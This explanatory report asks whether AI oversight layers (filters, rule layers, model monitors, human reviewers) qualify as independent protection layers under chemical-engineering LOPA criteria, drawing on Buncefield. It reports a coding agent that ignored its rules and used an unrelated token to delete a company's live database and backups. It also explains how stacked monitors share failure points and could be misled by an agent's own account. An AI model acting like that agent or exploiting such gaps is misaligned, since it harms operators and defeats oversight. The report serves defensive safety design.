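# Do AI oversight layers count as independent protection layers?

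## How engineers count protection layers, and why AI oversight is defended the same way

An AI oversight layer is any safeguard that checks an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions and can stop them or pass them to a person. Companies often put several layers around the same system so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Engineers call this defence in depth. The usual argument for it is that if each of two layers misses one harmful action in ten, the two together should miss about one in a hundred.

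Chemical engineers have done the same calculation for tanks, reactors and pipelines for about thirty years, using a method called layer of protection analysis (LOPA). They include a safeguard in the multiplication only if it passes a set of tests. The main test is independence, which means the safeguard must work regardless of what started the accident and whether the other safeguards fail. A safeguard that passes all the tests is called an independent protection layer (IPL). The question is whether AI oversight layers would pass and, if not, how much protection we can claim for a stack of them.

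### Where the method came from

In the late 1980s the trade association of American chemical manufacturers wrote "sufficient layers of protection" into its code of safety practice. That left open how many layers were sufficient. The first textbook on the subject, CCPS's *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), describes how plants used to settle the matter: by subjective argument, by emotional appeal, and occasionally "simply by the loudness or persistence of an individual". (CCPS is the Center for Chemical Process Safety, a branch of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, or AIChE.)

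CCPS had outlined a numerical alternative in its 1993 guidelines on plant automation, and several companies then developed their own versions. Their engineers compared results at a conference in Atlanta in October 1997 and agreed that the method needed a book. CCPS formed a team from Dow, DuPont, Shell, Union Carbide and other firms to write down what the industry was doing.

*Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the book's principal authors, describes a second motive for the method. Some early standards for automatic shutdown systems would have required a minimum grade of system for an accident of a given severity, with little regard for the safeguards a plant already had. Some of LOPA's originators wanted a way to show that those safeguards were enough. The method therefore began partly as a way to claim credit for existing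 safeguards, which may be one reason its rules about what counts are so strict. Some of the originators expected engineers to apply it to between 1 and 5 per cent of the accident scenarios they identified, but many companies now apply it to all of them, and the total probably runs to several million analyses.

### The tank calculation

LOPA examines one scenario at a time, pairing one cause with one consequence, such as a fuel tank overflowing during filling and the fire that follows. In 2005 a petrol tank at the Buncefield depot in England overflowed, and the explosions and fire engulfed 20 large storage tanks. The fire burned for five days, and the accident cost around £1 billion. Britain's safety regulator, the HSE, later commissioned *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, which covers studies of this scenario. The numbers below are round ones chosen to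 keep the arithmetic simple.

The analyst starts with the initiating event, the failure or error that sets the accident going. Here, the control system that should stop the filling fails. Suppose this happens 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Two safeguards stand between that failure and a spill. The first is a high-level alarm that prompts an operator to close a valve. The second is an automatic trip that shuts the inlet.

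Each safeguard has a probability of failure on demand (PFD). AIChE's *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* defines it as the probability that a system fails to perform its function when something challenges it. Give the alarm and its operator a PFD of 0.1, so that they fail one time in ten, and the trip a PFD of 0.01. The frequency of the accident is then the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by both PFDs:

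0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

That is one overflow in 10,000 years. Only the first number has a unit. The PFDs are pure fractions, and multiplying by each one reduces the frequency of events that the previous safeguard let through.

A safeguard's credit is the reduction in risk that an analyst attributes to it. The alarm's credit is a factor of ten, and the trip's is a factor of a hundred. Since the figures are mostly powers of ten, engineers often add the exponents instead of multiplying. For the tank, they add one for the initiating event, one for the alarm and two for the trip. Bridges and Dowell complain that companies buy software for this when nobody needs it "for a 1+1+2=4 calculation", which is also the sum for the tank. The answer is accurate to about an order of magnitude, which is all the method is meant to provide.

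If the company will tolerate this accident no more than once in 100,000 years, or 0.00001 per year, the tank's accident rate is ten times too high. Chambers (2020), in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, explains that an analyst can read the missing risk reduction as the PFD that a further safeguard must achieve, which here is 0.1. The company could add a third safeguard that fails no more than one time in ten, improve the trip until it fails only once in a thousand demands, or make the control system fail less often.

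### What a safeguard must show before it counts

The calculation assumes that the two PFDs can be multiplied. The chance that the alarm and the trip both fail is the chance that the alarm fails times the chance that the trip fails *given that the alarm has already failed*. LOPA uses 0.01 for the second probability, which is correct only if the trip is no more likely to fail when the alarm has failed. A stuck level gauge that feeds both would break this condition, and the overflow would happen more often than once in 10,000 years, even if each PFD were accurate on its own.

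For this reason independence is part of the definition. For AIChE, an IPL is a device, system or action that can keep a scenario from reaching its bad outcome regardless of the initiating event and of any other layer. AIChE lists seven core attributes, and in ordinary words they come to this:

- **Independence:** neither the initiating event nor the failure of another layer stops the safeguard from working.
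- **Functionality:** the safeguard can actually stop this scenario, and in time.
- **Integrity:** its design and upkeep support the risk reduction that the analyst claims for it.
- **Reliability:** it performs as intended, under stated conditions, for a stated period.
- **Auditability:** someone can inspect the records and tests and check the claim.
- **Access security:** people cannot switch it off or alter it without authority.
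- **Management of change:** the plant reviews any modification before making it.

Bridges and colleagues call independence the "most important rule" of layer of protection analysis (LOPA). If the safeguards are not independent, they write, an analyst cannot use LOPA and must use event trees or fault trees instead. An event tree works forward from the initiating event and branches at each safeguard, and the probability on a branch can depend on what happened at earlier branches. A fault tree works backward from the accident through the combinations of component failures that could cause it, and a component shared by two safeguards appears as a single component. Both methods take more work than LOPA, which is a shortcut for cases where the extra work would not change the result.

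### The same idea around an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can act, for instance by running commands or calling other software. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working in a test environment when it ran into a problem with its credentials. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single delete command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The command deleted the live system's storage and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds, without any confirmation step, according to Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Railway later restored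 the data.

In LOPA's terms, the initiating event was the agent's decision to delete, and the consequence was the loss of the data. PocketOS had safety rules written in the project's configuration, but they were instructions to the agent, and the agent disregarded them. Engineers don't count a rule as a protection layer if it depends on the good behaviour of the component whose misbehaviour starts the accident.

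A fuller stack would have put up to four kinds of layer between the command and the database. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has most of them, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how they are arranged.

A **filter** is a trained classifier that screens a model's inputs or outputs. Claude Code has one that scans whatever the agent reads (files, web pages, command output) for planted instructions that might hijack it, and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious. Crane's account doesn't involve a hijacking, so this filter would probably have had nothing to catch. That affects the count because LOPA gives credit scenario by scenario, and a good safeguard against one cause may do nothing against another.

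A **rule layer** consists of fixed, hand-written checks that use no model output. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tests one with 174 rules. Each rule is a text pattern that the software compares with the proposed action to reach a verdict of allow, warn, block or review. A pattern for deleting a storage volume would match the PocketOS command however sensible the agent's reasons sounded, but it would miss the same deletion if the command were worded in a way that the rule writers hadn't anticipated.

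A **monitor** is a language model that reads another model's actions or outputs and judges them. Some studies call it a judge, and Anthropic calls its own a classifier. Claude Code's monitor sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's commentary so that the agent could not talk the monitor into approving something. For the PocketOS command, the monitor would have had to determine whether anyone had asked for a deletion, which nobody had.

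The last layer is the **human reviewer**, who either approves each action or sees only those that the other layers escalate. Claude Code's auto mode uses the second arrangement, stopping and turning to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode has been the default on several of Anthropic's subscription plans since August 2026 (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), so many users now rely on the automatic layers instead of approving commands one by one.

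### The multiplication argument

The AI counterpart of the PFD is the miss rate, the share of harmful cases that a layer fails to stop. The joint miss rate is the share that every layer in a stack misses. Yang gives the argument for stacking with figures from his own tests. His rule layer missed 13.4 per cent of the actions it should have blocked and one of his monitors missed 10.5 per cent, so if their errors are independent, the pair should miss about 1.4 per cent. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) puts the same claim in general form, as a product of miss rates. In its example, which uses assumed figures, a chatbot's model refuses 60 per cent of malicious instructions, an input filter catches 70 per cent and an output filter catches 50 per cent. The share that gets through is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6 per cent, compared with 30 per cent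 for the best single layer.

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A harmful action takes effect only if every layer in the stack fails to stop it.
2. Tests have established each layer's miss rate for that kind of action, and the rate holds in real use.
3. The layers miss independently: none of them is likelier to miss an action because the others have missed it.
4. Therefore the joint miss rate is the product of the separate miss rates, and each added layer cuts it by that layer's full factor.

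Premise 1 depends on how the developer has connected the layers, and it can fail in ways that are easy to overlook. Claude Code's monitor works in two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage re-examines only what the first has flagged. An action therefore goes ahead if *either* stage clears it, which is the reverse of what premise 1 requires. On 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the first stage alone missed 6.6 per cent and the two together missed 17 per cent. Anyone who counted the two checks as two layers would expect the second to reduce misses, when it actually increased them. Anthropic treats the pair as a single layer, and accepted the higher miss rate because the second stage cut false alarms on ordinary traffic from 8.5 per cent to 0.4 per cent. Allow rules raise a similar problem. A user's standing permission to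 run any Python command would let such commands skip the monitor, so Anthropic suspends rules that broad while auto mode is on.

Premise 2 fails when someone applies the miss rate for one kind of harm to another. In Darapaneni and colleagues' worked example, the input filter stops 70 per cent of typed attacks but does almost nothing about instructions hidden in a document the system retrieves, because it does not check that document. Adding the filter lowers the success rate of those hidden attacks from 80 per cent to 76.

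Even if all three premises hold, the product gives only part of what an engineer needs, because LOPA also requires the frequency of the initiating event. If a company's agents propose a hundred destructive commands a year, a joint miss rate of 1.4 per cent lets through 1.4 of them a year on average, which no one would accept for a fuel depot. The tank's two safeguards have a joint PFD of 0.001 and face a demand once in ten years, so a demand gets past both about once in 10,000 years.

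The rest of this report examines premise 3. Developers stack these checks, in Yang's words, "on the assumption that their errors multiply". LOPA requires an engineer to verify that assumption. Before multiplying by the trip's failure probability of 0.01, the engineer must trace the alarm and the trip through their sensors, logic and maintenance staff, looking for any single failure that would disable both.

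## What makes two safeguards dependent

Tracing the parts of the alarm and the trip tests their independence because a safeguard's independence depends on what it needs to do its job. A layer must be independent of both the initiating event and the other layers. The definition in AIChE's *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)* includes the "action" of another layer, so one layer can compromise another's independence even when it works as intended. For example, a filter that strips suspicious text from a document before the monitor reads it might remove the words that would have alerted the monitor.

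For the tank, the condition for multiplying must cover the control system as well as the alarm. If I is the initiating event, A a failure of the alarm and T a failure of the trip, it reads

P(T | I and A) = P(T)

A power cut that stops the control system may also stop the trip. The initiating event then makes the trip more likely to fail, even if the alarm and the trip share no parts.

Engineers look for shared parts because joint failures are too rare to count. Chambers and Pearson (2011) note in *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* that the standard for automatic shutdown systems allows two layers to share a component if that component is much less likely to fail than the rest of the layers. They warn that this is hard to demonstrate, because an analyst must account for mistakes in software, design and operation as well as for parts wearing out.

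### Redundancy, diversity and separation

Engineers commonly make safeguards less dependent in three ways, each of which is easy to mistake for independence itself. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) defines all three in its guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023). Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, whether the ways are identical or different. Diversity means making them different, so that one cause is less likely to defeat them all. Segregation means keeping them apart, by distance or by a barrier such as a fire wall.

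Each of these measures protects against some causes of failure but not others. A second identical pump helps when the first wears out, but not when the design is faulty. A pump of another make protects against the faulty design, but a fire in the pump room destroys both. A wall between them stops the fire from spreading, but the pumps can still fail together if they share a power supply. ONR cites the Fukushima accident of 2011 as an extreme case, in which a single event disrupted all the safety systems "regardless of diversity, layout or segregation". ONR concludes that safety systems should not all depend on the same electrical power.

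An AI developer can make the same partial improvements. Two copies of a monitor are redundant, a monitor and a rule layer are diverse, and two checks on separate servers are segregated. Whether each pair is independent depends on what its two safeguards still share.

Engineers also distinguish common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards, from common-mode failure, in which the safeguards also fail in the same way. The international electrical vocabulary's entry for the latter, Electropedia's *common mode failure* (2014), uses the phrase "in the same manner or mode". ONR gives a fire as an example of common cause, and a crew forgetting to reset several pumps after maintenance as an example of common mode. The distinction affects what an analyst looks for. When two monitors approve the same bad command for the same bad reason, the resemblance points to a shared cause.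 But a network fault could make a filter time out and let everything through while also stopping a reviewer's screen from updating. Those two failures look unrelated, so an analyst searching for matching errors would miss the connection.

### Buncefield

The overflow at Buncefield began with a delivery of petrol into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. A gauge displayed the tank's level in the control room and could sound three alarms at successive heights. A separate high-level switch, set above those alarms, was meant to shut the inlet valves automatically and sound a final alarm.

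The official account of the causes is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH (control of major accident hazards) Competent Authority, which combined HSE and the Environment Agency. The gauge stuck at 3.05 a.m. The tank went on filling, but the reading stayed below all three alarm levels, so no alarm sounded in the control room. The switch did not respond either. Petrol began to spill at 5.37, and more than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after six. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one.

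The three alarms failed with the gauge because they used its reading. An analyst who takes a stuck gauge as the initiating event therefore can't give them any credit, even if they work well at other times.

The switch was a different device with a different fault. It had a test lever, which a padlock held in the working position. TAV Engineering, which made the switch, had not explained the padlock's purpose to Motherwell Control Systems, which installed it. Motherwell's staff apparently thought the padlock was there to prevent tampering and left it off. After a test, the unlocked lever could stay in or drop into a position that disabled the switch.

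The two faults were linked through the people who looked after the equipment, so an engineer tracing wires and sensors would not have found the connection. Motherwell also maintained the gauge, which had stuck 14 times in little more than three months without anyone establishing why. Staff at the depot did not reliably log faults in either device, and management never examined the two together. According to the Competent Authority, the unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, while the switch was so often out of action that staff relied more on the gauge.

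Some of this was just unreliability. A gauge that sticks about once a week and a switch that doesn't work will soon fail together even if nothing connects them. But the same contractor and poor fault reporting had let both devices get into that state, so an analyst who had used ordinary failure rates would have been wrong about both.

After the fire, investigators recommended automatic overfill protection that was "physically and electrically separate and independent" from the gauge (UKOPA, the pipeline operators' association, 2008). Physical and electrical separation are the easier parts of independence to inspect, but checking them would not have revealed the missing padlock.

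### What companies claimed for their own tanks

Fuel companies then sent the regulator LOPA studies of their own tanks, and the HSE review covers 15 of them, seven in detail. Many failed to show that their layers were independent. Often the same level sensor or controller appeared to serve two layers. One study counted the gauge both as the initial failure that leads to the accident and as a layer of protection against it. In 11 of the 15, the two layers were an alarm on the gauge and a separate high-level alarm, and both needed an operator to respond.

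For example, Company G (the review withholds names) claimed three layers: a manual emergency shutdown with a PFD of 0.4, alarms on the gauge with 0.3, and an automatic valve trip with 0.42. Their product is about 0.05, a twentyfold reduction in risk. But the company's list of initiating events included failure of the gauge. When an accident starts that way, the alarms give no protection, and the product of the other two PFDs is 0.4 × 0.42, or about 0.17. The reduction is then sixfold at best, and only if an operator without a working gauge still thinks to press the shutdown button. HSE's reviewers wrote that the layers "appeared to have too many common components to be effective".

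Company F credited the control system's alarms and the operator's response with a tenfold reduction in risk, although it had already counted failure of the gauge as an initiating event. Its calculation implied that the tank needed no further protection. The reviewers thought that correcting this and other possible errors could mean that an automatic shutdown system was required.

The reviewers worked from documents without knowledge of the sites, and they put no number on "many". Still, the mistake persisted after the industry published guidance in December 2009. The regulator then asked for fresh studies from the 50 British sites concerned, and Chambers and Pearson report that these studies also treated dependence inconsistently. Some still claimed credit for a gauge's alarm in accidents that began with the gauge failing. Chambers and Pearson also point to a less obvious shared part, the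 shut-off valve. If it jams, neither the gauge's alarm nor the supposedly independent alarm can stop the flow.

### Four kinds of dependence and their AI counterparts

ONR sorts dependence into functional, spatial, inherent and human-error types. These categories are for nuclear plants, but each has a fairly close counterpart in AI oversight.

Safeguards are functionally dependent when they need the same service, such as electricity or cooling water. For AI layers, the services are hosting, logging and the software that connects a model to its tools. If a filter, a monitor and a reviewer's screen all get their record of the agent's actions from one logging service, all three will miss any action that isn't logged. *Evaluating Protection Layers That Are Not Independent* (2008), a conference paper for process engineers, describes layers like these as "almost" independent because they share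 only a utility, instrument component or location. It models such cases with fault trees and weighs the benefits of some sharing against the cost of full separation. AI developers can easily fix part of this problem by making the agent stop whenever a check doesn't respond, so that an outage at the hosting company halts the work instead of letting it continue unchecked. This doesn't help when the logging service is running but the log is incomplete.

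Two safeguards are spatially dependent when one event can damage both because they share a location, like the two pumps in one room. In software, the shared location can be a machine, an account or a set of permissions, and whatever gains control of it can damage everything inside it. At PocketOS, a single delete command could erase both the storage and the backups. If a monitor runs under the same account as the agent it watches, an agent that can change files there may also be able to change the monitor's settings.

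Two safeguards are inherently dependent when they share characteristics, such as an operating principle or a way of failing. For AI oversight layers, the equivalent is a shared model family or shared training data. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, use "substrate" for everything technical that an AI system's behaviour depends on, including its base model, fine-tuning data, tools, guardrails and hosting. They argue that a planted instruction that hijacks an agent will tend to work on a monitor from the same model family too, because the monitor will probably miss whatever the agent missed.

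The last of ONR's types is dependence through human error in design, manufacture, operation or maintenance, as at Buncefield. ONR suggests using different maintenance teams, and reports that poor maintenance at one generating site left many safety systems badly corroded. In AI oversight, one team may write the rule layer, the monitor's instructions and the test cases, all from one description of what counts as harmful. Any harm missing from that description will be missing from every layer and from the tests, so the tests won't reveal the gap. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a hand-written check shares no model with the agent but can still contain the same misunderstanding if the people who wrote it and the people who configured the agent both misread the task.

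Safeguards that share no parts or people can still be dependent, because they tend to miss the same hard cases. Decades ago, software engineers found that separately written versions of a program failed on the same difficult inputs. Similarly, a monitor, a rule layer and a tired reviewer may all miss a destructive command disguised as routine maintenance.

### When every layer reads the same account

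Safeguards can also depend on the same source of information, which matters more for AI than for tanks. A level switch touches the petrol in the tank, but most AI oversight layers receive only a description of what is happening, often from a single source.

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) studies groups of reviewers who must approve an action before it takes effect. If three different models consult the same out-of-date monitoring data, their three approvals amount to only one independent approval. He and Yu measure this dependence by counting the smallest number of original faults that could reach enough reviewers to get a bad action approved. For example, if two reviewers must both approve an action and they query different services that read from the same database, one fault in that database can mislead both, although it appears to take two.

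Adding reviewers to a weak panel may not increase the number of faults needed to approve an action wrongly. Suppose any three approvals out of five are enough, and three of the reviewers rely on the same stale data feed. That one fault can decide the vote. Adding a sixth and a seventh reviewer does not raise the number of faults needed if three approvals are still enough, because the three who share the feed can still approve the action by themselves. If every layer in a stack can block an action, the stack works like a panel that requires unanimity, and the number of faults needed is the fewest that could reach every layer. Adding a layer can then increase that number, provided the new layer draws on a separate source.

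He and Yu support all this with proofs and simulations. However, a fault that reaches a reviewer may not make it fail, and the count covers only the faults that someone thought to list. The count is best used to rule out claims. If it is one, the stack has a single point of failure, regardless of each layer's separate miss rate.

The worst source for two safeguards to share is the agent's own account of what it is doing. If an agent writes that the user asked it to clear out old test data, a monitor that reads this sentence and a human reviewer who reads a summary of it both rely on the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary from Claude Code's monitor, which removes one such dependence. The reviewer who receives an escalated case needs similar protection, such as a direct view of the storage volume.

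Records can also mislead without anyone altering them. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a provider of verification services whose reader stopped after 8,388,608 bytes. In 74 cases it returned exactly that amount, so those files may have been longer. A digital signature on a truncated record would be valid even though the record covered only the beginning of the file. Every layer that used the reader would evaluate the same fragment, including a rule layer that uses no model.

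### Alignment methods that fail under the same conditions

A stack of safeguards often includes the model's own trained disposition to refuse. Developers combine several training methods, and these methods might also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. All ten would fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but one time in ten if their failures coincided perfectly, in which case nine of the techniques would add no protection.

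Dung and Mai took seven techniques and asked of each whether it would be likely to break down under seven conditions. The conditions were these:

- developers find the technique too costly to use;
- AI capabilities advance to extremes or in sudden jumps;
- a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour;
- AI systems collude;
- training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, spreads to bad behaviour generally;
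- judging work turns out to be little easier than doing it;
- a model carries the wrong lesson from training into new situations.

The overlap was greatest among the cheap methods that fit the way companies already train models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (people rate a model's answers, and training favours the highly rated ones) was vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. The variant that uses an AI system as the rater was vulnerable to the same five and to collusion, as was weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Because the three methods share these five vulnerabilities, a developer should count them as nearly one protection.

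Other pairs appeared less dependent. Representation engineering, which alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty, was vulnerable to only two conditions. Debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, was vulnerable to five. The only condition they shared was the AI carrying the wrong lesson into new situations, which threatened six of the seven techniques. The exception was Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, but Dung and Mai expect it to be too costly for companies under competitive pressure to adopt.

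The comparison rests on the two authors' judgement, as they acknowledge, and no entry in their table is based on an experiment. The table and the text also disagree in places. The table lists iterated amplification (people break hard tasks into parts for AI helpers, then train a stronger model on the result) as vulnerable to neither deception nor collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both. A shared vulnerability also doesn't mean that two methods' failures are correlated, because they might both be at risk from deceptive models and still fail on different models.

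The study also covers only ways of making a model safe through its training and design. Dung and Mai exclude monitoring and safety evaluations, which they suggest are promising additions because they work differently. The version published in conference proceedings (Dung and Mai 2026) replaces "safety mechanisms" in the subtitle with the more accurate "alignment mechanisms". The study gives a reason to doubt that a model's training contains several independent layers, but it does not settle whether a filter or monitor outside the model is independent of that training.

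### Grading a checker's independence

A yes-or-no judgment of a checker's independence doesn't show which kind of dependence it has. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading the checker from 0 to 3 on three questions: who controls it, which technical components it shares with the system it checks, and who could have altered the evidence it reads. They designed the scheme for audits of AI agents, but the questions apply equally well to an oversight layer.

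| Grade | Who controls the checker | What it shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Model, prompts, guardrails, tools and hosting | The agent, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, with a different model version | The operator or provider, who keeps the logs |
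| 2 | An outside organisation that the operator pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, and only by faking a record before signing it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, with enforceable access | No trained component, and no data path | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware behind the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the grades for control, components and evidence. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the example of an agent that checks a company's invoices. The internal audit team sets up a second agent from the same model family to repeat the checks, using the provider's logs. This audit gets 1 for control, 0 for components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0 even though a separate team runs it. If an outside firm instead uses another vendor's model, a fixed rule engine for matching invoices and tamper-evident records from secure hardware, the grades are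 2, 3 and 3, and the overall grade is 2.

One of their rules caps the grade for shared components at 1 if a vendor won't disclose what a model was built from, because "unknown is not independent". This cap is likely to apply often. LOPA also puts the burden of proof on whoever claims independence.

Taking the lowest grade has drawbacks, which Ghanem and Al-Bander acknowledge. In their calculations, an internal team with a well-separated checker and excellent records (1, 3, 3) surfaces and reports 51.6 per cent of the faults in its worst category. A checker with middling marks throughout (2, 2, 2) surfaces and reports only 45.8 per cent, yet gets the higher grade. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose the values behind these percentages, so the results illustrate the scheme but don't test it. The three separate marks are more useful than the single grade because they show a developer which dependency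 to work on.

The scheme compares a checker with the thing it checks. When the agent's own error starts the accident, this comparison corresponds to the first half of AIChE's definition, independence from the initiating event. A stack of layers must also meet the second half, independence from the other layers. Assessing a filter, a monitor and a human reviewer therefore takes three comparisons with the agent and three between layers.

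### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer builds two monitors from one base model and instructs one to act as a security engineer and the other as a database administrator. Differences in instructions, persona or random seed are what He and Yu call nominal diversity. The second copy can still help, because a model's verdict can vary from one run to the next and a repeat may catch a slip, which is what redundancy is for. But it will not catch a kind of harm that the base model fails to recognise. ONR does not accept several lines of identical equipment as an adequate demonstration of redundancy, and a LOPA analyst should count the pair as one layer.

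The two copies may count as separate layers if they read different evidence. For example, if one reads the agent's command and the other queries the database to see what the command would affect, a single corrupted log can no longer mislead both. There is a case for counting two layers in that scenario, but they are still only one layer in a scenario where both see the true facts and misjudge them.

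Using monitors from two vendors provides real diversity, and ONR lists different suppliers as one form of it. But ONR also expects operators to show, where practicable, that the suppliers don't buy their parts from the same subcontractor. For language models, the closest equivalent is shared training data, which nobody can check for if a vendor keeps its data secret. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent judges, although they were scoring text, not guarding actions. Yang tested judges on agents' actions and found that models from several vendors missed the same ones far more often than they would if their errors were independent. In contrast, a rule layer and one judge had a joint miss rate close to the product of their separate miss rates, as independence predicts. Two vendors are still better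 than one, but the developer has to measure the pair's joint miss rate before claiming credit for both.

**A monitor derived from the model it watches.** A developer might fine-tune a copy of the agent's own model as its monitor, perhaps because no other model understands the task as well. When the accident starts with the agent's misjudgement, this monitor fails the first half of the definition, because it probably shares whatever led the agent to think the deletion was acceptable. Ghanem and Al-Bander illustrate the loss by supposing that agent and checker each miss one fault in ten, and that 90 per cent of a same-family checker's misses come from causes it shares with the agent. The checker then catches about 10 per cent of the faults that the agent missed, while an independent checker would catch 90 per cent.

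Different fine-tuning or new instructions may lower that shared fraction, but the developer would have to show by how much. Until then, the monitor should get no credit against the agent's own errors. It could still get some credit against accidents that start elsewhere. If a software fault garbles a command after the agent issues it, and the monitor reads the garbled version, the monitor's similarity to the agent is no particular reason to expect it to miss the error.

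## What else a layer must show before it earns credit

Independence is only one of the seven attributes that AIChE lists for an independent protection layer, so a monitor can be independent of the agent it watches and still earn no credit. For example, it might come from another vendor, use its own evidence and be managed by another team, but finish checking a command a second after the command has run.

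The other six attributes are functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. *Is It Really An Independent Protection Layer?* (2010), a conference paper that draws on more than 15 years of work with LOPA, reports frequent confusion about them among analysts, safeguard installers and the people who run the plant.

### The six attributes applied to AI layers

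The table gives the main thing a developer would have to show, or watch for, under each attribute.

| Attribute | Filter | Monitor | Rule layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Recognises mainly what resembles its training data | Can judge unfamiliar actions, but must answer before the action runs | Answers at once, but misses wordings its authors did not foresee |
| Integrity | Miss rate on a fresh sample of real traffic | The same, with repeat runs because verdicts vary | Same text, same verdict, but the miss rate still needs measuring |
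| Reliability | Can decay as inputs change | Can decay as inputs change | Can decay as tools and commands change |
| Auditability | Stored scores and planted test inputs | Stored verdicts, with model version and prompt | Readable rules and automated tests |
| Access security | Control over weights and threshold | Control over prompt and settings; the text under review may also carry instructions | Control over the rule file and its exceptions |
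| Management of change | Retest after retraining or a new threshold | Retest after a new model, prompt or provider | Review and retest after each edit |

For functionality, Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a process-safety consultancy, requires a layer to work in real service conditions, not just in a demonstration, and in every operating mode where the accident can happen. The layer must also respond in time, even if other layers have failed. A monitor that reviews an agent's log once an hour could not have stopped the nine-second deletion at PocketOS.

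Integrity and reliability are the pair most easily confused. A relief valve might have enough integrity to justify a PFD of 0.01 when it leaves the workshop, but not enough reliability to maintain that figure after a year in acid. Bridges and colleagues warn against taking a valve's PFD from a handbook because the same valve performs very differently in clean gas and in acid.

Rule layers look strong on integrity because a developer can work out exactly what they will do with a given text. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) argues that fixed, symbolic checks are a practical way to get the guarantees that cautious companies need. But such a guarantee means only that a rule will work as written, and a harm may take a form that no rule describes. Yang's rule layer missed about 6 per cent of harmful actions in each of two sets of cases that its developers had used to tune or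 patch the rules. It missed 52.9 per cent in a third set, which covered cloud accounts, software pipelines and other areas the rules did not target.

Monitors' verdicts also vary. Yang gave each of three models about 100 cases a second time, one by one instead of in batches of ten. The models repeated their earlier verdicts in 84 to 90 per cent of cases.

The most practical source on auditability is the British guidance that followed Buncefield. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* gives four questions to ask about any layer: how its performance could degrade, what to check, how often to check it, and how to confirm that someone does the checks. To answer the second question, a developer could plant harmless imitations of destructive commands and count how many the layer stops. The records matter as much as the tests. Nobody can reproduce one set of verdicts in Yang's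 study because it came without a model version, date or settings.

Bridges and colleagues would also count it as a near miss when someone finds a layer in a failed state, or when only the last one or two layers kept an event from becoming an accident. They think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every loss, and estimate that companies actually report about two. An AI developer who logs only the harm that gets past every layer also loses the information that near misses provide.

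Access security includes protection against cyber attacks as well as physical measures such as locked cabinets. Someone who can't change a language model monitor's settings may still be able to persuade it through the text it reads, which an attacker can't do to a rule layer.

Under management of change, a model update is a modification that needs review, and it can make a layer worse. Yang tested two versions of Anthropic's Sonnet model on the same 560 harmful actions. The older version missed 21 and the newer one missed 95, a difference Yang attributes mostly to the version. A developer who measured the older model and then accepted the upgrade would have claimed more than four times the protection they had. They might not have known about the upgrade, since a provider in the same study served a model version that Yang had not requested.

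### A layer must detect, decide and act

Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, sums up functionality as "Detect, Decide, Deflect". A layer must notice the danger, decide what to do and do it, all without help from another layer. Passive barriers, such as the wall around a tank, are an exception. Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory uses "detect – think – do" for the same test. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, notes that companies' claims for operators often cover only detection.

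Dowell gives the example of a safeguard that plants used to record as "PAHH-702", the label of a high-pressure alarm. An alarm doesn't lower the pressure, so the full layer is the operator closing manual valve 703 in response to alarm 702. An auditor should ask whether the valve has a handle, when someone last turned it, and whether a tree branch has grown through the wheel.

Like the alarm, a monitor that writes a suspicion score to a dashboard is not a layer by itself. It becomes one only when a threshold turns the score into a decision and some mechanism holds the command back. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a design for guarding AI agents, uses several specialised checks to produce verdicts and a separate mechanism to enforce them. Neither the checks nor the mechanism deserves credit without the other.

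Claude Code's filter for planted instructions is a less obvious case, because its warnings work only if the agent heeds them. If the accident begins with the agent falling for the planted instructions, the layer's last step depends on the component that has just failed. The filter may still be worth having, because a warned agent is probably harder to hijack, but that benefit belongs in the estimate of how often the initiating event occurs. The British guidance treats aids to tank operators similarly. Software that warns of a stuck gauge can support a better reliability figure for the operator, but it isn't a separate protection layer.

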